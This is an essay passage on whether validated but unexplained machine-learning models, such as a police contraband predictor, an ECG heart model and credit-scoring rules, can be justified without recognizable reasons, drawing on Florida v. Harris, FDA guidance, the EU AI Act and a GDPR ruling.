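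This reply makes the Contraband Detector much less mysterious, but the tests it relies on need a variable that someone can name and change. Testers can change only a person's race when it has its own column in a spreadsheet, but they can't do this in a chest X-ray because nobody knows which features of the image reveal race. They could still compare the model's error rates for Black and white patients to see whether it performs worse for one group.

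Selbst leaves it to judges to notice when a model lacks a relevant fact, and the same difficulty arises there. A judge needs to know which facts the model used, because adding one it has already used would count that fact twice. If the model uses a list of six facts, she can see that the Super Bowl isn't on it. If the Contraband Detector worked from satellite photographs, she could not tell whether its output already reflected the moving van outside the house.

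### Why courts accept a dog's alert

American courts already accept alerts from drug-sniffing dogs, even though no judge can examine the dogs' reasons. In *Florida v. Harris* (2013), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a search based mainly on the behavior of Aldo, a German shepherd trained to detect five drugs. According to the opinion (reproduced on FindLaw), an officer stopped Clayton Harris's truck because its license plate had expired, and Aldo signaled that he smelled drugs at the driver's door handle. The officer found none of the five drugs, but he found ingredients for making methamphetamine, including 200 loose pills and 8,000 matches. When he stopped Harris again later, Aldo signaled at the same door, and the officer found nothing of interest.

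Florida's highest court had ruled that the police needed records of how Aldo, a drug-detection dog, had performed on the road, including his false alarms. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the US Supreme Court, thought controlled tests were better evidence, because trainers hide drugs in some vehicles and not others, so they know when the dog is wrong. On the road, nobody notices when a dog misses drugs, because the officer doesn't search the car. An apparent false alarm may also be correct, since a smell can remain after the drugs have gone. If the police show that a dog did well in controlled tests and the defendant doesn't dispute it, a court should find probable cause. The defendant may argue that the tests were too easy, or that something went wrong with this alert, such as the officer prompting the dog.

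Judges who trust drug-sniffing dogs come close to accepting validation in place of reasons. A dog could easily be less accurate than the Contraband Detector, so accuracy may not be why judges trust dogs more. If a dog signals at 95% of cars that contain drugs and 5% of cars that don't, and one car in 100 contains drugs, only about 16% of its alerts will be right. Out of 1,000 cars, it will signal at about 9.5 of the 10 with drugs and 49.5 of the 990 without. The figure should be higher than 16% if officers use the dog only on drivers they already suspect. Controlled tests can't show how much higher, because the trainers decide how many of the cars contain drugs.

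Brennan-Marquez distinguishes a drug-sniffing dog from the Contraband Detector by what the officer can add. An officer who watches a dog alert may notice a reason to doubt it. One court rejected a well-trained dog's alert mainly because of sweltering heat and unfamiliar conditions. Another sent a case back for trial because the dog might have been reacting to the smell of money rather than to drugs on it. The Contraband Detector produces an address, with no scene to observe. This explanation seems incomplete, since officers could go and look at the apartment. Their real difficulty would be knowing which of the things they saw there mattered.

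Officers can judge a dog's alert because they know what the dog responds to. They can't detect the smell of drugs themselves, but they know it exists and can cling to a door handle. The Supreme Court excused Aldo's two apparent mistakes because Harris regularly used methamphetamine and had probably left its smell on the handle. If nobody had known what Aldo was responding to, the justices would have had no explanation for either mistake.

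Controlled tests also depend on knowing what the detector responds to. Trainers can hide drugs in any car, because a dog will respond to them anywhere. Nobody could test the Contraband Detector by hiding a gun in a stranger's apartment, because it works from data about the home and the people in it. Its record has to come from real searches, and the police have no reason to search the homes it doesn't flag. Innocent people can usually avoid setting off a dog by keeping away from drugs, but the Contraband Detector might flag them for joining a political group.

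Suppose engineers built an electronic nose whose workings nobody understood, and it found hidden explosives in every controlled test. A court that followed *Harris* would probably accept its alerts as readily as a dog's. EchoNext is harder to defend because nobody has identified what it responds to in a tracing. But its main input comes from the patient's own heart, and doctors can check any flag with a scan.

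### Records of how people built the model

A judge who knew exactly which rule a model followed might still be unable to say whether the rule was fair. Selbst and Barocas argue that when people hear a rule described, they usually judge it by intuition, without noticing that they are doing so. Most of us immediately think it is fair for a bank to refuse loans to people who have missed three payments, and unfair for it to refuse everyone from one side of town.

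People may understand a rule but be unable to judge whether it is fair, because they don't know why it works. Suppose a bank refuses loans to anyone whose phone battery was below 20% when they applied, and such people really do default more often. The rule seems reasonable if the reason is that careless people let their batteries run down, but unfair if the reason is that poor people have old phones. The bank may not know which is true. There will be many rules like this, since people value machine learning partly because it finds connections they would never have guessed. Selbst and Barocas therefore recommend asking for an explanation of how people developed the model, as well as of the model itself.

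The bank's records could show what it counted as a default, whose loans it studied, which other rules it tried, and whether anyone checked the effect on poorer applicants. People can judge these choices without having an opinion about batteries or being told why batteries predict defaults. If the records showed that a rule based on missed payments predicted defaults almost as well and turned away far fewer poor people who would have repaid, the bank would have a hard time defending the battery rule. It would be in a much better position if it had looked carefully for such an alternative and found none.

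Records are less useful for finding mistakes that the developers never suspected. A careful team could document every step of building a heart model without realizing that the model had learned to recognize a brand of ECG recorder. Developers also usually write the records themselves, so a regulator would need enough access to check them.

Even complete and honest records justify only adopting a rule. An applicant whose battery was low because she had spent all day on a train can't tell from those records whether she is an exception. The bank could have an employee look at other evidence, such as three years of rent payments. Those payments would support her application regardless of what a low battery indicates, just as a recent normal scan counts against a flag regardless of what the model detected.

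### Patients who prefer the more accurate test

It is tempting to say that doctors owe every patient a justification, because it is the patient's body and he can't properly consent to something he doesn't understand. But a doctor who withheld a better test because nobody could explain it would not obviously be respecting him. Suppose a hospital has two tests for a heart disease. Cardiologists understand what the first one measures, but not what the second one detects. The two give equally many false alarms, and 100 patients have the disease:

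| Patients with the disease | Found by the explained test | Found by the unexplained test |
|---|---|---|
| 90 without a pacemaker | 45 | 72 |
| 10 with a pacemaker | 5 | 3 |
| All 100 | 50 | 75 |

A man without a pacemaker could reasonably choose the unexplained test, since it would find his disease 80% of the time instead of 50%. If his doctor never offered it and he later fell ill, he would have good reason to complain. A man with a pacemaker should choose the explained test. To make a sensible choice, each needs to know how well the tests work for people like him, which validation can measure. Few patients understand how an ultrasound scan works either, and nobody thinks this prevents them from consenting to one.

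This reply depends largely on the patient's freedom to refuse. His doctor can tell him how often the model is right, what will happen if he agrees to a scan, and that nobody knows what the model detected. The reply is weaker for decisions that depend on the patient's own priorities, such as the mastectomy in Holm's example.

Hospitals also make decisions that patients can't refuse. Suppose two people need the last intensive care bed, and the hospital gives it to the one a model rates as more likely to survive. The other patient is then in much the same position as Lyra. The hospital could say that everyone, before falling ill, would have wanted the bed to go to the patient with the better chance. This is a good argument for using an accurate model, provided it works about equally well for everyone. People with pacemakers might have objected from the start if they had known the model was often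 wrong about them. Even a patient who had agreed to the policy could want to check that the hospital had not made a mistake in his case.

### US rules on software that advises doctors

Under US law, whether software counts as a medical device depends partly on whether clinicians can review the reasons for its recommendations. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that advises clinicians, but only if it lets them "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that they don't rely mainly on the software. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), nonbinding guidance issued on January 29, gives the current official interpretation.

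To qualify for FDA's exemption, software needs recognizable reasons for its recommendations, even if it has been validated. FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language how they built the algorithm, whose data they used, and how it performed in clinical studies. But the software's recommendations should also be based on information whose meaning the clinician can be expected to understand. For example, FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules against a program that predicts heart trouble from a patient's weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a standard blood test. If the developer adds genetic data with no established relevance to the prediction, the rules apply. They would probably also apply to the invented hospital rule about soup and block capitals, since no accepted source connects either with relapse.

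The exemption also doesn't cover software that analyzes medical images or signals such as an ECG, even if a clinician understands it well. EchoNext is therefore a medical device. The FDA cleared it based on test results without identifying the patterns it uses, so in this case validation took the place of recognizable reasons. A developer who uses unrecognized evidence can still sell a product in the United States, but the FDA has to oversee it. These rules concern what clinicians can review, and they don't give patients a right to an explanation.

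### European rights to an explanation

The EU's AI Act has one article on human oversight and another on explanation. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand a system's abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, stay alert to automation bias, and override or stop the system.

Article 14 did not yet apply in December 2026. The EU had postponed it in July through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which mentions delays in preparing technical standards. The amended timetable, in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, sets dates of December 2, 2027, and August 2, 2028. The earlier date applies to the rules for uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include law enforcement and credit assessment, according to National Law Review. Makers of medical devices have until the later date, according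 to Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*.

Validation could probably meet much of Article 14 of the EU AI Act. It can show an overseer how often a system's flags are right and which patients it serves badly, and the article doesn't say she must recognize the evidence behind each flag. She must be able to override the system, but she may have no way to tell when she should. Once the article applies, courts will have to decide how much understanding "effective" oversight requires.

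If a decision based on a high-risk AI system significantly harms someone, Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives them the right to ask the organization that used the system for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies from August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*, and the July amendment did not postpone it. But it covers only Annex III systems, and the rules classifying them as high-risk don't apply until December 2027, so it may have little effect before then. It would not normally help a patient whose doctor used an ECG model, because such models fall under the rules for medical devices.

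A success rate alone would probably not satisfy Article 86, because it is not an element of the decision about one person. A lender might comply by naming the facts that lowered an applicant's score, even if nobody knew why those facts predict default.

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. On February 27, 2025, the EU Court of Justice explained what this means in case C-203/22. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet rated the customer a poor risk. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to turn their personal data into that result. A complex formula would not be enough, but telling the customer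 how different data would have changed the result might be. If a company objects that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to a court or data protection authority, which decides how much the customer may see.

Validation can't replace this explanation, because figures about other customers don't show how the company used this customer's data. But the explanation doesn't have to give a reason the customer would recognize as a good one. A bank that used the battery rule could tell a rejected applicant that she would have got the loan if her battery had been above 20%. That would seem to meet the court's standard, but she still wouldn't know why her battery mattered. If the bank had instead scored a recording of her voice using a pattern nobody could name, it might not be able to describe any change she would understand.
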